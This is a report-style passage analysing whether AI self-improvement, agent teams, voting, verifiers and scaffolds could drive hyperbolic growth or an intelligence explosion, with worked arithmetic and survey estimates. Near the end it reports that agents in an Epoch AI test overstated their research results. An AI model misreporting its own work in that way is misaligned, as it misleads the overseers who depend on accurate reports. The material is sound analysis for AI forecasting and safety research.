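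Diminishing returns do not rule out hyperbolic growth. Ord takes a standard economic model in which ideas become harder to find and adds AI systems that can do research. If better AI increases the research workforce faster than the difficulty rises, the model can still produce hyperbolic growth. Thorstad argues that proponents of such growth must provide strong evidence for it, not that it is impossible.

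One of Thorstad's objections applies especially well to claims about composition. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support this, he compared Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a relatively small difference in their design ability led to a large difference in what they designed (the computer versus nothing important).

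Thorstad replies that this is a single point in history, from a time when the easiest discoveries were still available. An intelligence explosion would require the relationship to hold through many rounds of improvement. A successful scaffold is also a single point. If it triples a model's output today, the next scaffold may triple it again or add 5 per cent, and we cannot tell which from one comparison.

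### When the combination is the feedback

The best rejoinder is that the simple models leave out what the system is working on. A threefold gain at AI research could bring the next system sooner, whereas the same gain at making video games would only improve the games. In the case of AI research, the level of usefulness reached would then affect the growth rate. Ord lists early examples of AI contributing to its own development, such as finding better training algorithms, designing a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new systems and running experiments. Much of this work needs a model with tools and tests, because a model alone cannot run an experiment. Combining these parts might therefore create the feedback that hyperbolic growth requires.

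This is a good answer to anyone who thinks composition could never affect the growth rate, but a feedback loop can run forever and still achieve little. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of an AI system whose every improvement is half the size of the last. If it starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, it can improve itself infinitely many times without reaching 2. The problems might also get harder faster than the system gets better at solving them, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake".

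The strength of the loop depends partly on whether more copies of an AI system produce more research. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. A reader objected that a second copy of an AI system, unlike a second human researcher, brings no new ideas or training. Copies of a single engineer would likewise all have the same blind spots.

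Davidson's co-author replied that copies can retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few copies might increase output proportionally, but expected the returns to fall as the number grew. In that case, a group of copies would still exceed any single copy, but each added copy would contribute less to the loop.

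Davidson and a co-author also defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they consider much better supported than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Showing that growth won't be hyperbolic therefore doesn't show that progress will be slow enough to be safe.

Bottlenecks matter less if researchers can work around them. A reader of *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, pointed out that one input can often replace another. Researchers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. The baseline model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that research labour can replace computing power quite easily, which would let the loop accelerate. But the supporting data are limited, and computing power could still be the constraint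 if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading models.

More recent evidence is also mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists quickly diminishing returns among the best evidence against acceleration, noting that people have widely, if informally, observed them when AI systems improve algorithms on their own. It also lists the possibility that much apparent progress in algorithms may really come from better data. Filtering the text used in early training seems to give a one-time boost, but the data for later training might be easier to keep expanding, because AI systems could help design the exercises their successors learn from.

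## How a system comes to exceed its components, and where the gains stop

The simplest way to combine components is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If each answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers is right 78 per cent of the time. All three are right 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right another 44 per cent (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3).

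The table extends the calculation to more voters and adds two less favourable cases. In the first, each voter is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but on a tenth of the questions the voters all make the same mistake. In the second, each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

| Voters | 70% right, independent errors | 70% right, same error on a tenth of questions | 40% right, one rival answer |
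|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | 2% |

Adding voters brings diminishing returns even in the best case. The first two extra voters raise accuracy by about eight points and the next two by five, but it takes six more to add another eight. With shared errors, accuracy cannot pass 90 per cent however many voters are added. When voters are wrong more often than right, voting makes the system worse, although the right answer can still win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Voting doesn't change the voters, so it has no effect on how fast they improve.

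Shared errors are common. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. No vote among these models could score above 94.8 per cent, nor could a router, a program that sends each question to the model it judges most likely to answer correctly. An estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together would have put the shared failures at only about 2 per cent. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but pairwise comparisons seem to overstate how well large pools of models can perform.

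The gains below the ceiling are also hard to achieve. On a mix of older tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent. A perfect router, which would pick a model with the right answer whenever there was one, would have scored 96.7. Chen tested four real routers. The most successful captured 9 per cent of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and two did worse than using the best overall model every time. The fourth, a language model, chose that best overall model for every question. When the strongest models disagree, it is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which one will be right.

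Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Capability Frontier*. They calculated that choosing the best of 21 models for each question would cut errors by an average of 54 per cent across 16 benchmarks, and that choosing among several outputs from every model would cut them by 82 per cent. They describe such performance as achievable today, but the first figure assumes a selector that knows each model's true chance of success on each question, and the second assumes a judge that never errs and costs nothing. The 54 per cent figure also averages the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so a benchmark with few errors counts as much as one with many. Average accuracy rises from 82.4 to 88.8 per cent, which removes only about 36 per cent of the errors.

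Letting the voters talk to one another can help them pool evidence, but it also makes their errors less independent. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested this with a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Sixteen agents did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

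### Trying until something passes

Some kinds of work can be judged almost perfectly. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, and a good test suite can catch most faults in a program. A system with such a verifier needs only one of its attempts to be right, not a majority.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its tries. The chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so a system that makes 50 tries succeeds about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single try. Returns fall here too, since the first ten tries add about 40 percentage points to the success rate and the last ten add only about five.

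The calculation assumes that the model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on each try. If it instead always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, 50 tries will solve no more problems than one try.

The verifier also has to reject wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred. Since wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones, only 84 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, the figure drops to 34 per cent. More tries make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they do not improve these percentages.

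An experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 depended heavily on its verifier. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The compiler had 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000, and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and other feedback, because agents with a faulty verifier would solve the wrong problem.

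While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the team tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having sixteen agents did not help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. But this remedy relied on an existing, working compiler, and a project without a precedent would have had nothing comparable to check against.

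The agents eventually ran out of improvements they could make. New features kept breaking old ones, and the new compiler's code was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

Sampling does not make the model better at its next attempt. It can affect growth indirectly if developers train a later model on the answers that passed the check. If no program can check the answers, people must check them, and their time limits how many attempts are worth making.

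### Long chains of steps

Small differences in reliability matter most in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, a system completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes them 90 per cent of the time. Improving each step by less than one percentage point therefore more than doubles the system's success rate over 100 steps. The longest chain the system can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

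This arithmetic can make steady progress look hyperbolic. The length of chain a system can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so halving the error rate every year doubles the length every year, which is exponential growth. If the error rate instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a quarter of a percentage point each year, the length grows from 69 steps to 92, 138 and 277, then becomes infinite in the fourth year, when the error rate reaches zero. This is the same hyperbola as in the table of growth curves at the beginning, apart from the starting value, even though nothing in the system has accelerated its own improvement. Errors are unlikely to fall by equal amounts all the way to zero, because the last ones are often the hardest to remove.

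A system can also correct mistakes as it goes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had been failing with more than five or six disks.

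Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls voted on every move, and an answer won when it was three votes ahead of any other. The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from muddled reasoning. It completed the puzzle without error.

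If one call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million, so two-thirds of million-move runs would fail. A lead of four cuts the risk to about one in 100 million per move, so 99 per cent of runs would succeed. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer mistakes than this example assumes, so a lead of three was enough.

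Each extra vote in the required lead therefore lets the system attempt a task about a hundred times as long, but the system still has to compute every move. A task 100 times as long needs 100 times as many moves and a lead of five votes instead of four, so it takes about 125 times as many calls. The length of the task grows slightly more slowly than the computing power used, and completing one task doesn't reduce the computing power needed for the next.

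The result also depends on a puzzle that suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether it could devise one. Each move was easy, and separate calls to the model rarely produced the same error. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. If the model had favoured a wrong answer there, more votes would have made failure more likely, and a single wrong move would have ruined the whole run.

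How developers divide a task can matter as much as how many components they use. *Position* (Meyerson and Qiu, 2025) compares two ways to remove bugs from a large program. In the first, a tester and a debugger pass the entire program back and forth, rereading all its earlier versions each time, much as some agent teams modelled on human jobs do. In the second, they examine one function at a time. For a program with 100 functions and 10 bugs, the second method reduces the computation needed for debugging by a factor of roughly 100,000, ignoring constants. But it requires a complete and correct description of what every function should do, and developers can make the switch only once.

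### Dividing work among agents

Most real tasks are not divided into equal steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave lone agents and teams the same computing budget. In financial analysis, the average success rate was 35 per cent for a lone agent and 63 per cent for a team with a coordinator. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings, and the coordinator combined what they found.

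The same approach did badly in a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe and moved the blocks. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could have done both immediately. The team then used much of its budget on messages. Every kind of team did worse than a lone agent, which succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Teams whose agents did not communicate did worst, at 17 per cent.

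Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse than a lone agent when the lone agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, since on office tasks a lone agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time and one type of team did slightly better. The statistical model behind the threshold explained 37 per cent of the variation in results that were not used to fit it.

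Kim and colleagues also checked whether better models brought accelerating gains. Success rates rose roughly linearly with a general index of model ability, and allowing the line to curve upwards did not improve the fit. This is weak evidence about long-run growth, because the models covered a limited range and a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it does not support the idea that teams compound improvements in the underlying model.

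The models in those experiments had mostly learned to work alone. By 2026 OpenAI was training some models alongside other agents and giving them tools to exchange messages. Noam Brown, who researches this at the company, said messages from other agents had disrupted earlier models' reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

More recent results are better for teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ten agents that share their findings on a forum with ten that work separately for the same length of time. The team won on 8 of the 12 tasks. On one of these, classifying the nodes of a network, it scored 79.0 on average, while the best of the separate agents scored 69.1. Since both groups had ten agents, the gain must have come from what they shared.

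Adding a manager to assign the work made these teams worse. On another task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. But a coordinator had helped in the financial tests, and the programming company Cursor needed a hierarchy when it used agents to build a web browser. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor first let equal agents coordinate through a shared file, but the agents spent so long waiting for access to it that 20 of them produced only as much as one to three would have.

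Cursor then had planning agents divide up the project and workers complete the pieces without talking to one another. The number of tokens the system processed grew in proportion to the number of agents, and at its peak it made about 1,000 changes to the code per hour. To reach that speed, Cursor had to accept a small, steady rate of errors. When Lin required every change to be perfect, a single typing mistake could stall the whole system as agents crowded in to fix it. An agent that checked and merged all the work also became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. The browser worked as a proof of concept, but its quality had not kept pace with the volume of code, and Lin admits in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software".

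### What larger teams buy

Teams usually cost more, and they are not always faster. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent with four or five workers scored higher than a lone agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. The gains were largest on easy tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a team and a lone agent the same working time on research tasks, followed by a final write-up with no time limit. The team, made up of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all AI agents, lost when it had 3 minutes because it spent part of that time planning and hiring, but it won when it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes.

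As teams grow, they spend more of their effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency in web development rises with the number of agents, then levels off and falls. In a Minecraft experiment with 50 agents, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of bone meal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*.

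Economists describe this loss with a parameter called λ. N workers finish a job as fast as N^λ workers would with no wasted effort, so λ = 1 means that nothing is lost. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, doubling the number of agents makes the team 41 to 62 per cent faster. A hundred agents work as fast as 10 to 25 perfectly coordinated ones would, and 10,000 work as fast as 100 to 630. Better training might raise λ, but even at λ = 1, doubling the size of a team would only double its speed.

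Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. Going from 1 agent to 10 brought the largest improvement. With two hours each, a team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mainly saved time.

The best-known success of a very large team of agents may have had little to do with the team's size. In 2026 about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But Brown said he wouldn't give the agents' teamwork even 10 per cent of the credit, because the main reason for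 the success was a very powerful model. He also had no evidence that the work needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because it was too expensive.

Some evidence suggests that teams of agents do more than save time. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher than lone agents on certain benchmarks, even when the lone agents had ample time and resources. In one case, only a team completed the task. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether teams offer more than speed, because there are few examples.

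Teamwork contributes more directly to its own growth than the other mechanisms described here, because teams can speed up the AI research that produces better models. Brown did not expect that research to become a hundred times faster any time soon, but he thought it could become three times faster.

### How much scaffolds add

Crediting these gains to the combination requires separating them from improvements in the model, and people have disagreed about this for years. After AutoGPT and similar programs disappointed, some observers concluded that the models had never been as capable as they seemed. Others replied that new software often takes years to work well, so a failed first attempt is weak evidence of what scaffolds can eventually do.

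The case for scaffolds grew stronger in early 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web repeatedly and writes a report, and within about two weeks Perplexity, a much smaller company, had a similar product. Perplexity's product scored about 21 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, against about 27 per cent for OpenAI's. That left little time to train a model, which suggests that much of the performance came from the way the system searched and combined its results. But Perplexity was copying a design that OpenAI had already shown to work, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly a scaffold can spread than of how often developers will find a new one.

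Sceptics could accept this example and still argue that scaffolds had added very little to general-purpose software engineering. They expected developers to get most of the same benefits by giving a model a few general tools and training it to use them. On this view, a scaffold gives users early access to abilities that later models will have anyway.

Some large gains also come from removing a fault in the scaffold. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes one case on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where the standard scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. OpenAI researchers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a condensed record of earlier events. Its score on the public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The scaffold had kept the model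 from using much of its ability, so correcting it brought a large but one-time gain.

A scaffold may also do little more than encourage the model to try harder. In July 2026 OpenAI published the prompt that led ChatGPT to prove a 50-year-old mathematical conjecture. The prompt included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

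Models have since taken over some of what developers used to build by hand. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes how people wrote elaborate chains of prompts to lead a model through a task, but newer models planned the steps better themselves. Its author had expected groups of agents to need careful human management for some time, then found that models could learn to organise the work too. The history of the compiler project also suggests that the model matters. Early Claude 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project, and only Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

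This makes the lasting contribution of scaffolds hard to measure. A developer who compares a new model in a new scaffold with an old model in an old scaffold will see only the combined effect of both changes, and part of the scaffold's advantage may disappear when the next model can do the same work on its own. Progress in scaffolds could speed up if AI systems began to write and test them with little human help, but the gains described above came mostly from people redesigning the software around a model.

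## When self-improvement would produce hyperbolic growth

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, each improvement would increase the research effort behind the next one but also use up one of the easier discoveries. Whether growth became hyperbolic would depend on which effect was stronger, and economists have an equation for comparing them.

### Research effort against difficulty

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

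dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which described teams of agents in the previous section, is 1 if no effort is wasted and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A fixed team can keep A growing exponentially if β = 0, but achieves a smaller percentage gain each year if β is above 0. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially anyway because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

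Ord shows how AI could change this. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power. With an amount C of computing power, the research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r from the start of the report, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic only when r is above 1, so λ has to exceed β.

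If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.3. When A doubles, effective research effort rises by 74 per cent and difficulty by 41 per cent, so the percentage growth rate rises by 23 per cent. Each doubling therefore takes 81 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5.3 years, at which point A goes to infinity.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is 0.8. A doubling of A now raises effort by 32 per cent and difficulty by 52 per cent, so each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes four years. AI is still improving itself and A never stops growing, but A grows roughly as the fifth power of time, slower than any exponential.

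In practice, companies keep buying chips, so C rises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore calls the model with fixed computing power conservative in this respect. In the slower of the two cases, if computing power doubles every year, A eventually quadruples every year. That growth is very fast but still only exponential, and it lasts only as long as computing power keeps doubling.

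### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research (and often, confusingly, also r). The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so it has the same threshold as the exponent. It is 1.6 in the faster case above and 0.67 in the slower one. Dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour gives a rough estimate of the ratio.

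In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They put the ratio between 1 and 4. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses their work alongside later work by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill, and an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues.

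| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range that excludes values below 1.

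Small differences in these numbers have large effects on forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and on the same curve software quality becomes infinite about two months later. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard model does not allow λ to exceed 1. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, reaching tenfold speed takes about 23 months instead of 17.

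Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the estimates. The data come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, and some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, and that part would shrink if computing power stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, including better scaffolds, so the true returns could be higher. The omitted gains include those from combining components, so the omission directly affects the argument about them. Finally, economists have tested the equation mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

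*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the software loop feedback between fields of research, and between research and the economy that pays for it. As with software alone, growth is hyperbolic only if the combined loops overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

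Forethought estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that software could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The more likely routes are slower because new factories take years to build. Surveyed AI researchers were more sceptical about a quick explosion. Their median probability of explosive growth two years after AI reaches a broadly human level was 20 per cent, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

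### More tasks and cheaper work

The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers supplies the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Growth accelerates without limit only if both improve fast enough.

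A scaffold that lets a language model run experiments for the first time raises capability in this sense. In Tadepalli's model, such a gain can't sustain an acceleration unless AI labour also keeps getting cheaper, and scaffolds often make it more expensive, as in the game-making comparison. Tadepalli's model also counts better work on an existing task as a gain in efficiency, so a scaffold could help in that way too, but only if it kept improving the work.

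Efficiency seems to be the tighter constraint. Tadepalli estimates its returns at 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum needed is twice as efficient. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, which depends on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that AI research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's test tasks.

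Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of them from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. An estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on science questions implies that algorithms make AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year. In another study, retraining old designs with and without particular innovations showed that nearly all the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on increasing scale, and that the rest amounted to only about 9 per cent a year. If 9 per cent were the right figure for a world with fixed computing power, the returns would be about 0.1, and self-improvement would quickly slow down.

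### The time each round takes

To find out whether superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain. If dA/dt = f(A), the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. With time measured in years, the total is one year for f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite. Starting from 10, A would be about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it would never become infinite. Ord thinks such an equation could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, with each one's contribution rising with the logarithm of their number.

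In continuous models, this kind of growth falls in a narrow gap between exponential and singular growth. Ord argues that the gap is much wider in practice, because improvements come in rounds. A company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each round adds A² to A. The continuous version of this rule gives a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. With separate rounds, A starts at 1 and rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, A is still finite after any number of years. Larger gains would not change this, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

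Under Ord's Singularity Theorem, growth in rounds produces a singularity if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time (the Zeno condition) and A grows without bound (the boundlessness condition). If the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds add up to about 101 years, and A becomes infinite by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

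Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers speed up their own computers, meets both conditions, because A keeps doubling and all the doublings fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four, which take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, would still bring A to 16 after three years and nine months. From then on, growth would be exponential, with A doubling every three months and so growing 16-fold a year. A would be 32 at year four, instead of infinite, and 512 at year five.

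A floor of about this length is realistic for some loops. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either method can help.

Other loops range from an agent redesigning its scaffold, which can take seconds, to replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips, which could take decades. The scaffold loop therefore comes closest to meeting the condition on time. But if its gains soon run out, as Ord expects, it falls well short on boundlessness. Anyone who infers a singularity directly from combined components has to explain why those gains would continue.

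Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than at first, and then flattens as AI approaches some ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the data closely while the rounds are getting shorter, then fail once their length stops changing.

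Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that growth is singular. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month and 20 per cent in the next, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month. The measure would multiply by about 310 in the first year and by about 80 million over two years, but it would never reach infinity. Whether growth looks superexponential can also depend on the measure chosen. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would reveal more about where growth was heading.

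### Computers and coordination

Computing power could slow the self-improvement loop if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms do not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

One reply is that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. But small experiments may show little about which ideas work at much larger scales. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his figure of 49 per cent does not account for this limit.

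Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have compensated by letting models practise on problems whose answers software can check. The same approach partly suits AI research, because agents can test a change and quickly see whether it helps. In a field such as biology, feedback is slower and more expensive.

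Falling returns to extra researchers are a separate problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take about a factor of ten, if expert AI systems need no more computing power than today's models. If these replaced 5,000 people and λ were 1, research would go 4,000 times as fast. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate described earlier for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, it would go only about 60 to 330 times as fast. Growth would then be hyperbolic only if β were lower still.

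Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, for example, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. Experiments in AI also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so there is a limit at any given time to how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply.

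Better ways of dividing and combining work can raise that ceiling, so composition directly affects the growth rate. Trammell cites Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard condition still determines whether growth explodes. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. On this account, hyperbolic growth requires more than λ being greater than β.

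Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and sees several ways around the ceiling. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share all their results, which could let many more of them work together, though this gain would come only once. Each system might also become better at choosing what to try, which would speed up research without adding researchers. At present, though, the copies have the same blind spots, which limits how much extra copies can add.

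Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and find the group size at which extra agents stopped helping. They could then check whether better scaffolds and coordination tools changed that size.

### AI's current share of the research

Most of these models describe AI that does all or nearly all of the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test of how close current systems are to doing that. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the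 human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents the study, points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. One training method and two papers are a small sample. Still, the failures were in finding ideas that work, which is the part of research that AI would most need to do in the models of self-improvement.

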